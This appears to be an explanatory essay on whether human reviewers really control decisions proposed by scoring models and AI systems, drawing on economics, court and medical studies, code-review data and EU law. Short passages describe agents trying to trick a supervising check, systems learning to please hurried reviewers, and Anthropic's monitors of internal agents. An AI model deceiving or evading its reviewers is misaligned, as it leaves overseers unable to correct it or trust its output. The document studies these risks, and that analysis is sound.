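If *B* is 1,000 and α is 0.8, this comes to 200 + 576 = 776. She could also delegate the choice, which in this model means giving up the right to overrule him. He would then choose whenever he was informed, and take her suggestion when only she was informed. She could expect *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, or 720 + 20 = 740.

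So the right to overrule is worth 36. It makes a difference only when the manager and the analyst are both informed, which happens in 18% of cases, and prefer different loans. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same loan, so they disagree in a fifth of that 18%. The manager therefore overrules the analyst in 3.6% of cases.

She might still give up the right, because an analyst who can be overruled has less reason to investigate. His work is wasted whenever she is informed and wants something else. If delegating raised his chance of being informed from 90% to 96%, and hers stayed at 20%, she would be as well off as before. But hers would probably fall, since she would have less reason to look into the candidates. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate matters relatively unimportant to them, or on which they can trust the subordinate.

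### How a superior loses control

A manager who keeps the right to decide can still lose control if she becomes less likely to be informed. The most familiar cause is overload, since a manager who supervises ten analysts instead of two has less time for each proposal. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best with some overload, because analysts work harder when they know their manager is too busy to interfere. She couldn't get the same result by promising to stay away, because nobody would believe she would do so when a proposal looked worth checking.

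Urgency has a similar effect, because the sooner an opportunity expires, the less worthwhile it is to delay it for a proper check. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they became involved only when it arrived. Having several superiors can also weaken control. If five equal partners own the bank, a partner who investigates a loan does all the work for a fifth of the gain, so each may leave it to the others.

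Paying the analyst for good results increases his real authority too. He investigates more, so he more often has something to propose, and the manager has less reason to check his proposals.

The manager may also approve a loan for the sake of her reputation, even when she knows she would prefer another. She accepts the analyst's choices on small matters so that he and his colleagues keep taking the initiative, and she steps in when a lot is at stake. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, in which she approves because she doesn't know enough to do anything else.

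### When a scoring model makes the proposals

Overload and urgency also matter in a bank that uses software, because they affect the person who reviews the proposals. An officer with two minutes for each file will seldom know enough to judge a recommendation, whether it comes from an analyst or a model that predicts defaults.

The rest of the theory depends on the analyst having interests of his own. A default model gets no private benefit from a loan and won't work harder if the bank stops overruling it, so the bank gains no initiative by delegating to it. The model also won't withhold information that an officer might use to reject its recommendation. The bank may have other reasons to let it settle cases, such as speed or cost.

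The model's recommendations can still depart from what the bank wants. For example, the model may predict default accurately, but the bank may also want to keep customers for twenty years. In that case α is below 1 because of the prediction target the bank chose, so the bank should correct the target. Changing the model's incentives would achieve nothing. If another company supplied the model, that company does have interests, which may have influenced the design.

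The analyst and the default model also differ in the 8% of cases where neither the manager nor the analyst is informed. The analyst admits that he doesn't know, because a disastrous loan would hurt him too. The model isn't harmed by a bad loan, and it returns a number for every applicant, even one unlike anybody in the bank's records. If an officer is informed about a fifth of the files and accepts the model's recommendation on the rest, the model's output decides 80% of cases, compared with 72% for the analyst's recommendation. The bank can program the model to pass unfamiliar applicants to a person, but somebody has to think of this and define "unfamiliar".

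### Leaving the last word with a person

People who work alongside a machine respond to incentives. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to an employer who must choose whether an employee or an AI system makes the final decision. The AI is informed with probability *E* at no extra cost, and when informed it picks the best option for the employer. The employee must make an effort to become informed, and when he succeeds he picks the option he likes best. Whichever of them makes the final decision accepts the other's proposal if they have none of their own.

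Suppose the AI is informed in half of all cases. When informed, it chooses the employer's favourite option, which is worth 1,000 to the employer, while an informed employee chooses their own favourite, which is worth 900 to the employer. If the employee were informed in 60% of cases under either arrangement, giving the AI the last word would be worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 900 = 770 to the employer. Giving it to the employee would be worth 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 740.

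But the arrangement affects how hard he works. Suppose his favourite option is worth 0.8 to him and the employer's favourite 0.4. If he has the last word and learns nothing, he can expect 0.2, because the AI has an even chance of supplying the employer's favourite. Becoming informed raises this to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. If the AI has the last word, what he learns matters only when the AI is uninformed, which is half the time, so his average gain is 0.4. With effort costs of *e*²/2, his best choice of *e* equals the gain. He therefore becomes informed in 60% of cases if he has the last word and 40% if the AI does.

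| Arrangement | How often the employee is informed | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 720 |
| AI advises, employee has the last word | 60% | 740 |
| AI has the last word | 40% | 680 |

The employer should leave the last word with the employee, even though his choices are worse for the employer than the AI's, because an employee under AI authority is tempted, as Athey and colleagues put it, to "fall asleep at the wheel". In this example, the AI should get the last word only if it is informed in more than 87.5% of cases.

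They also show that an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, because the employee then works harder. An AI that recommends options the employee particularly dislikes can have the same effect, since he will make an effort to prevent them.

These results depend heavily on how people respond to the machine, which the model assumes instead of measuring. If loan officers would examine files just as carefully without the final decision, the argument for leaving it with them would fail. The model also assumes that the AI either has complete information about the options or has nothing to propose. A system that predicts loan defaults breaks this assumption if it gives a confident score to an applicant it cannot assess, and the bank would then have another reason to keep an attentive officer.

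### What the override rate leaves out

An organisation that leaves final decisions to its staff will want to know whether the staff really make them. Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, such as asking people, looking at whom the decisions benefit, or finding out whom others try to win over. The last method also applies to machines, since job applicants who word their CVs to suit a screening program evidently believe that the program matters.

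Another method is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. For a machine, this is the override rate, the share of its outputs that a human reviewer changes. The rate is easy to measure because software can record every change, but it is weak evidence of who is in control.

Suppose a bank's default model recommends 200 refusals, of which 40 are wrong. An officer reviews all 200 and reverses 4, 3 of them rightly. At another bank, a better model also recommends 200 refusals, but only 4 are wrong. The officer there also reverses 4, 3 of them rightly.

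| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 4 |
| Reversals | 4 | 4 |
| Right reversals | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 7.5% | 75% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 37 | 1 |

Both banks could report that their officers change 2% of recommendations. The second officer may well have examined every file and agreed with most of the recommendations, while the first officer probably examined few files. If she examines a random selection of files and catches every error in them, then catching 7.5% of the errors suggests that she examines about 7.5% of the files. That is roughly her *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model, although an estimate based on three caught errors is very uncertain.

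A high override rate can also mislead. An officer who reversed 20 of the first bank's 200 refusals at random would have an override rate of 10%. On average, she would correct 4 errors and make 16 new ones. She would have settled those 20 cases, but her reversals would not be evidence of careful review.

The share of errors the officer catches is harder to measure, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could ask a second team to assess a random sample of files without seeing the model's recommendations. It could also plant files with a known mistake and count how many the officer notices.

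### Powerless and powerful rubber stamps

Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship, because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be refused. A superior who never refuses a proposal may therefore have either very little control or a great deal.

A higher body that always appoints a committee's candidate may still influence who gets the job. If it would approve anyone, it is a powerless rubber stamp, and the committee makes the choice. But if the committee's members wanted to propose a friend with weak qualifications and dropped him because they knew the higher body would refuse, the higher body is a powerful rubber stamp. The prospect of refusal affected the committee's choice, even though the higher body has approved every candidate proposed to it.

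Confusing formal authority with real authority can do harm. When a committee proposes candidates to a higher body, members of that body who worry about looking powerless may reject good candidates to prove that they can. If they wrongly think they are powerful, they may let a bad committee keep proposing its friends for years.

A rubber stamp has power only if the proposer can foresee a refusal and adjust its proposals to avoid one. The bank's default model cannot do this, because it gives an applicant the same score whether a careful officer, a careless one or nobody will read it. An officer who always approves its recommendations therefore has no power, unless she would notice and stop a bad one.

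The nightly model does change, but it learns from repayments and defaults. If an officer reverses one of its refusals and the borrower repays, the model gains a record of a good loan. That record teaches it about similar borrowers, but not about what the officer is willing to approve.

A bank could instead train a system on its officers' approvals and refusals. The system would learn to avoid recommendations that officers refuse, so refusals might become rare. This resembles a subordinate's self-censorship, but it is less reliable. If training has ended, the system won't adjust when its reviewers become stricter. If training continues and the officers become careless, each careless approval makes similar recommendations more likely. The system may also learn to produce recommendations that look right to a hurried officer, which would lower the override rate without reducing errors.

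A language-model agent might respond to a possible refusal without being retrained. If the bank tells its repayment agent that a supervisor will reject any plan that leaves a borrower unable to pay his rent, the agent may avoid such plans before the supervisor has rejected any. But an agent that expects a check may also try to get around it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to trick a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI had set up. The threat of refusal restrains such an agent only if complying is easier than deceiving the reviewer.

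The bank could test whether the prospect of review improves the repayment agent's plans by telling the agent, in a random half of simulated cases, that nobody will review them. Worse plans in that half would show that it does. The default model doesn't need this test, because its scores cannot depend on who will read them.

The bank's power to refuse may still make the people who build a system more careful. A company that sells models for predicting loan defaults will test them more thoroughly if its customers might cancel their contracts. That gives the bank some influence over the model, but it doesn't protect a current applicant whom the system wrongly rejects if the officer approves the rejection.

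### Settling cases by choosing what people see

A reviewer can overrule only the proposals that reach her. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a program shows a recruiter the 50 it ranks highest. She reads all 50 applications carefully, ignores their order and invites 5 people from near the bottom of the list. She never sees the other 950 applications, though anyone watching her would say she made up her own mind.

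The program nevertheless made the final decision on 950 applications, rejecting them all. The recruiter chose independently, but only among the other 50, and rejected 45 of them. More than 95% of the people turned away therefore never had their applications read by a person.

Whether the program also settled who got the job depends on how closely its ranking matched her preferences. If the ranking had nothing to do with them, her favourite among the 1,000 would be on the list only one time in twenty. If it matched them perfectly, her favourite would always be on the list and she would appoint the same person as without the program. She would also have more control if she sometimes looked beyond the first 50, but a button that displays the rest doesn't give her that control if she never has time to press it.

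Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for control over which options come up for a decision and in what order. It can greatly affect the outcome even when someone else has a veto. Suppose the repayment agent's supervisor values a payment holiday for a certain borrower at 10, smaller instalments at 6 and going to court at 2. If she rejects the agent's proposal, the case goes to court. The agent proposes only smaller instalments, and she approves because 6 is better than 2. She may approve in every such case and never learn that a holiday was possible.

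She has some power, because her veto protects her against anything worse than court. But she gets her second choice every time, and no one could tell this from her perfect approval record or her satisfaction with each plan. Something similar can happen in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a subordinate can choose which of his findings to pass on.

The order in which a group votes on options can determine the result. Suppose a committee of three must choose between candidates A, B and C by majority vote, two candidates at a time. One member ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. If the committee first votes on B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. A program that draws up the voting schedule could therefore pick the winner without casting a vote or hiding a candidate.

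Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this kind of authority begins even earlier, when a system turns a person's situation into something an institution can process. Need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. A loan applicant has to describe herself in the terms the bank's model uses. For example, a baker who wants to open in a village without a bakery has no field for describing the customers who now drive to the next town.

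Ji is mainly concerned with people's decisions about their own lives, and fears that systems that rank careers or courses make some futures look realistic while others go unnoticed. People may then feel that they are choosing freely even though they have little ability left to question their options. One can object that career advisers and newspapers have always selected what people see, so a program that does the same is not necessarily deciding for them. Ji offers a philosophical argument and some individual stories, but does not measure how far people's ability to choose has declined.

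The objection is weaker for the 950 job applicants, because they had asked the employer for an answer and the ranking determined that answer. A newspaper that leaves out an advertisement hasn't turned anyone down, since no reader had applied to it for anything.

### Scales of automation

Engineers and management researchers often describe such arrangements with a scale from human control to full automation. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) extends the levels of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000 into a scale of twenty positions, ten with a person as the decision-maker and ten with an AI. In each set, the other party's involvement shrinks from one position to the next.

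At the start of each set, the other party supplies options and assistance. Further along, it either must approve each decision or can only veto it. After that it can observe decisions, and then only ask to be told about them. In the ninth position it doesn't know that a decision has been made. Doshi and Moore name the AI version of this position after WOPR, the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that begins to launch weapons without informing anyone. In the tenth position the decision-maker is fully autonomous.

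The scale is useful for describing procedures, and it has levels between "automated" and "human". But it cannot show who has real authority. An officer who approves recommendations after studying each file is at the same level as one who approves them without reading.

The labels can also conflict with Aghion and Tirole's terms. Doshi and Moore count the AI as the decision-maker even when a person must approve every decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person who may refuse any proposal keeps formal authority.

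Control of the options fits the scale least well. A program that supplies options to a human decision-maker falls at the decision-support end, so the recruiter's program would count as decision support even though it settled 950 of the 1,000 applications. It would be better to describe separately who selects the options, who picks one and who can reverse the result.

### Research that Claude "leads"

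Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has applied a scale of this type to its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is meant to show the public how much AI is contributing to building the next version of itself. The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current systems automate it.

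Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels of AI involvement. At level 0, no AI is involved. At level 3, the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no person involved.

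By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

"Leads" describes who carries out the work. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a new model is getting worse at arithmetic. Claude chooses which explanations to test, runs the experiments and reports that the training data are the cause. The researcher reads the report and orders new data. This would count as level 4, even though she chose the question and decided what to do about the answer. But Claude's choice of what to test limited which explanations could appear in the report. If she has no time to consider others, Claude may have had more influence on her order than "a person supervises" suggests. The 26% therefore doesn't measure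 the share of research decisions that Anthropic has handed to Claude, which could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's figures on supervision are hard to interpret for the same reason as the override rate. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents hardly ever attempted anything harmful, or that they often did and the monitor missed it. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to people.

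The ratings also need checking, because Anthropic used its own models to make them from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give Claude too much credit when a record mentions both Claude and a person. The apparent trend could also change if employees began to document Claude's work more fully. Anthropic could estimate these errors by asking outsiders to rate a sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures like this one.

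METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if people still make those contributions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

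## Whether human reviewers change what machines propose

A supervisor who approves an AI system's work may have influenced the result or merely accepted it, and the approval looks the same in the records. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) presents a way to calculate how much the person contributed.

### A measure of the human share

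The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice that goes either way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. Write *X* for the person's choice and *Y* for the system's output. The human share in the outcome is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's choice before anyone sees the system's output, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the output always predicts the choice, the human share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the choice, the share is 1.

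Suppose a bank's default model recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the rest, and a loan officer follows 90% of the recommendations of each type. *H*(*X*) is then 1 bit. The uncertainty about her decision that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 47%, although she overrides only one recommendation in ten. If she overrode one in fifty, her share would be 14%.

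The measure captures what the person adds to the system's output, regardless of quality, so an officer who decided every application by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. A low share, like a low override rate, does not prove that the officer was careless.

To test the measure, Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as quality inspectors. Each product appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and 40% of the products were defective. Defective products tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square beside the rectangle turned red if an automated system classified the product as defective and green if the system classified it as intact. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. For half the students, the researchers made the lengths harder to tell apart.

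| Student's task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people use the system as well as possible. Most of the predictions were roughly right, but students with the hard task and the accurate system contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by copying the square every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

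A second experiment, with 30 students, found a share of 43% in the same situation. When the students used a system that caught nearly all defective products but wrongly flagged 65% of intact ones, their share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. People therefore take back control from a capable system if it weighs the two possible errors differently than they do. A loan officer might do the same if the bank's cutoff seemed far too strict.

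After using each system, the students rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Across the six combinations of task and system in the two experiments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. Students with the hard task gave themselves 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. They evidently knew which system they contributed more with, but a rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, and averages can hide large individual errors. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed, so a reviewer who misjudges a system may also misjudge her own influence.

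With the accurate system, the coloured square accounted for more than half of what the students with the hard task did, but nobody would conclude that the square can make decisions. This measure, like the other studies of human review, concerns real authority. A system's large share in the outcome is not evidence that it has the capacity to decide.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It includes acting on a system's wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

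The students in Tel Aviv made the opposite mistake, which is also common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. Stronger systems may increase the losses, because more reviewers will be overruling systems that are better than they are.

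Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence or none. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly, so their results may not generalize well to careful specialists, though they may apply better to specialists with a long queue.

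### Judges with risk scores

Courts have used risk scores long enough to show what experienced officials do with them. Since July 2002, judges across Virginia have received a score for many people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If the score is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative to jail or prison.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the risk-score cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail or prison with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Fewer than half of all defendants with the recommendation received the alternative, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

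Many of the judges' overrides were not errors of prediction. Young people have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge may fully accept a nineteen-year-old's score and still think he deserves a lighter sentence. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

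Mistaken overrides are easier to identify in bail hearings, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. They estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

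Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges put too much weight on factors such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

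These judges had a lot of real authority, and most made release decisions less accurate by using it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cautions that the study covered only 62 judges.

The same review describes the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. Judges would often have made the same choice without the tool, so the 70% doesn't measure its influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that replacing the judge with the tool or a large language model would have worsened the classification of defendants.

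That seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but the studies used different tools and asked different questions. The trial was about whether to require cash bail, and its tool was too harsh. Neither result supports a general rule about whether judges should defer to an algorithm. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer trial in Utah that recorded all the information available to the judges, so it should be easier to establish what they based their overrides on.

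*Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, though most of the evidence is American and covers few tools. Recommendations can still affect judges without giving them new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of this research, notes that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

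Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who releases someone can point to a recommendation for leniency if that person reoffends. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the superior, but a recommendation can evidently gain some by protecting the judge from blame.

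### Clinicians with diagnostic models

In medicine, researchers can often compare a clinician's answer with a known diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, explains how to separate automation bias from ordinary error. Clinicians answer before seeing the AI's advice, and researchers count how often they switch from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the AI misled a clinician or she would have been wrong anyway.

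Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. But AI advice doesn't always improve decisions either. According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2023 study by Agarwal and co-authors found that AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

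Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of when doctors depart from written guidelines. In one, most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. In the other, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. A hospital that only counted departures would treat the two cases alike, although only the departures in the first study looked like mistakes.

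### Insurance doctors and batches of denials

A doctor's medical expertise cannot affect a decision if the doctor never opens the file. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to flag claims for tests and procedures that it did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

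At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. No one can read a patient's record that quickly, so if the figures are right, the software's list determined the outcome of nearly all of these claims, even though the doctors kept the formal authority to deny them.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system matched codes with simple technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. This is relevant to the charge that Cigna kept patients from getting treatment, though a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's response does not explain what the doctors contributed. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter to that question, because even simple code matching can decide a claim if nobody checks the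 result. The reported figures don't show how many denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' insurance terms.

### Programmers reviewing code

Software companies keep detailed records of code review, so researchers can observe what happens when machines produce more than people can check. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it takes effect.

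*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

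| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, no colleague reviewed almost a third of changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they are unlikely to have had less to comment on.

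The reviewers did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The decline in human review therefore looks more like overload than automation bias. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people who make the final decision will stay attentive, but reviewers can evidently become less attentive even when they keep the right to refuse.

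The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and the share of pull requests accepted fell only from 91% to 85%. Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews may have caught little. Defects may also not have surfaced yet, since these measures miss many of them. The study covers a single company that was enthusiastic about AI, and the tools were not assigned at random. Developers may have checked the AI-written changes they submitted, even when no colleague reviewed them.

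Studies of open-source software find similar gaps in review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for those that did. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review.

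The gap in review rates between AI-written code and other code depends on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. This is compatible with less frequent review, because code that nobody reviews produces no conversation.

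### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws and policies deal with the risks of automated systems by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, surveyed 41 such policies in 2022 and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises him as arguing that oversight policies function as rubber stamps in practice.

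Green also thinks the rules can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty system that it could not otherwise defend, because it can say that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for an outcome she hardly influenced. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

The reported practice at Cigna fits Green's description well, since a doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgement. The courts fit it less well, because judges in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city often overrode recommendations instead of simply approving them. This is only partly reassuring, because Green argues that oversight fails to correct faulty systems, and most of the bail judges added errors of their own.

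Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from poor working conditions, which organisations can improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what a reviewer needs. She must know she may override the system, and she needs training that includes cases where it is known to be wrong. She should be able to see how confident the system is and what its limits are. Overriding it must not harm her career, as it could if her employer measures how many cases she completes.

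Experiments support parts of this reply. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. But they preferred and trusted designs without this requirement, so an organisation that lets its staff choose will probably end up with the less effective design. In the label-checking experiment, which also supports the reply, people let more errors stand when correcting them took more work. The evidence on time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that its effect on automation bias may depend on the task.

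The evidence on training reviewers is mostly indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public abandoned their own first answer for contradictory AI advice in 9.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Military education may have made the cadets more independent, but the academy also selects its students, and the study did not train anyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching bail judges to focus on the information the best judges use, but have not yet tried it.

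The judges show that the right to refuse has an effect of its own, but it does not guarantee that people will refuse the right things. None of these studies gave some reviewers training, enough time and a secure right to refuse, then compared the errors they caught with those caught by reviewers under ordinary conditions. A health insurer or a bank could run that experiment with its own staff. The reply to Green is plausible, but until someone runs the experiment, an organisation cannot cite it as evidence that its own reviewers are in control.

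## How the law decides whether a decision was automated

An organisation may have to state whether its decisions are legally automated even if it cannot prove that its reviewers are in control. Many legal systems give people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, so courts and regulators need a working definition of an automated decision. Their definitions differ so much that the same loan refusal can count as an automated decision under one law and not count as a decision at all under another.

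### The SCHUFA case

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then it must provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a human step in and to contest the result. The GDPR does not define "decision".

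The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for lenders and other businesses. It predicts a person's behaviour from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

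OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. Nathan Genicot recounts in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined how it calculated scores. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

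This defence has some merit. If 85.96% was the estimated probability that OQ would repay, her probability of default was 14.04%. A bank that accepted default probabilities of up to 14.3% would have approved her, but her lender refused.

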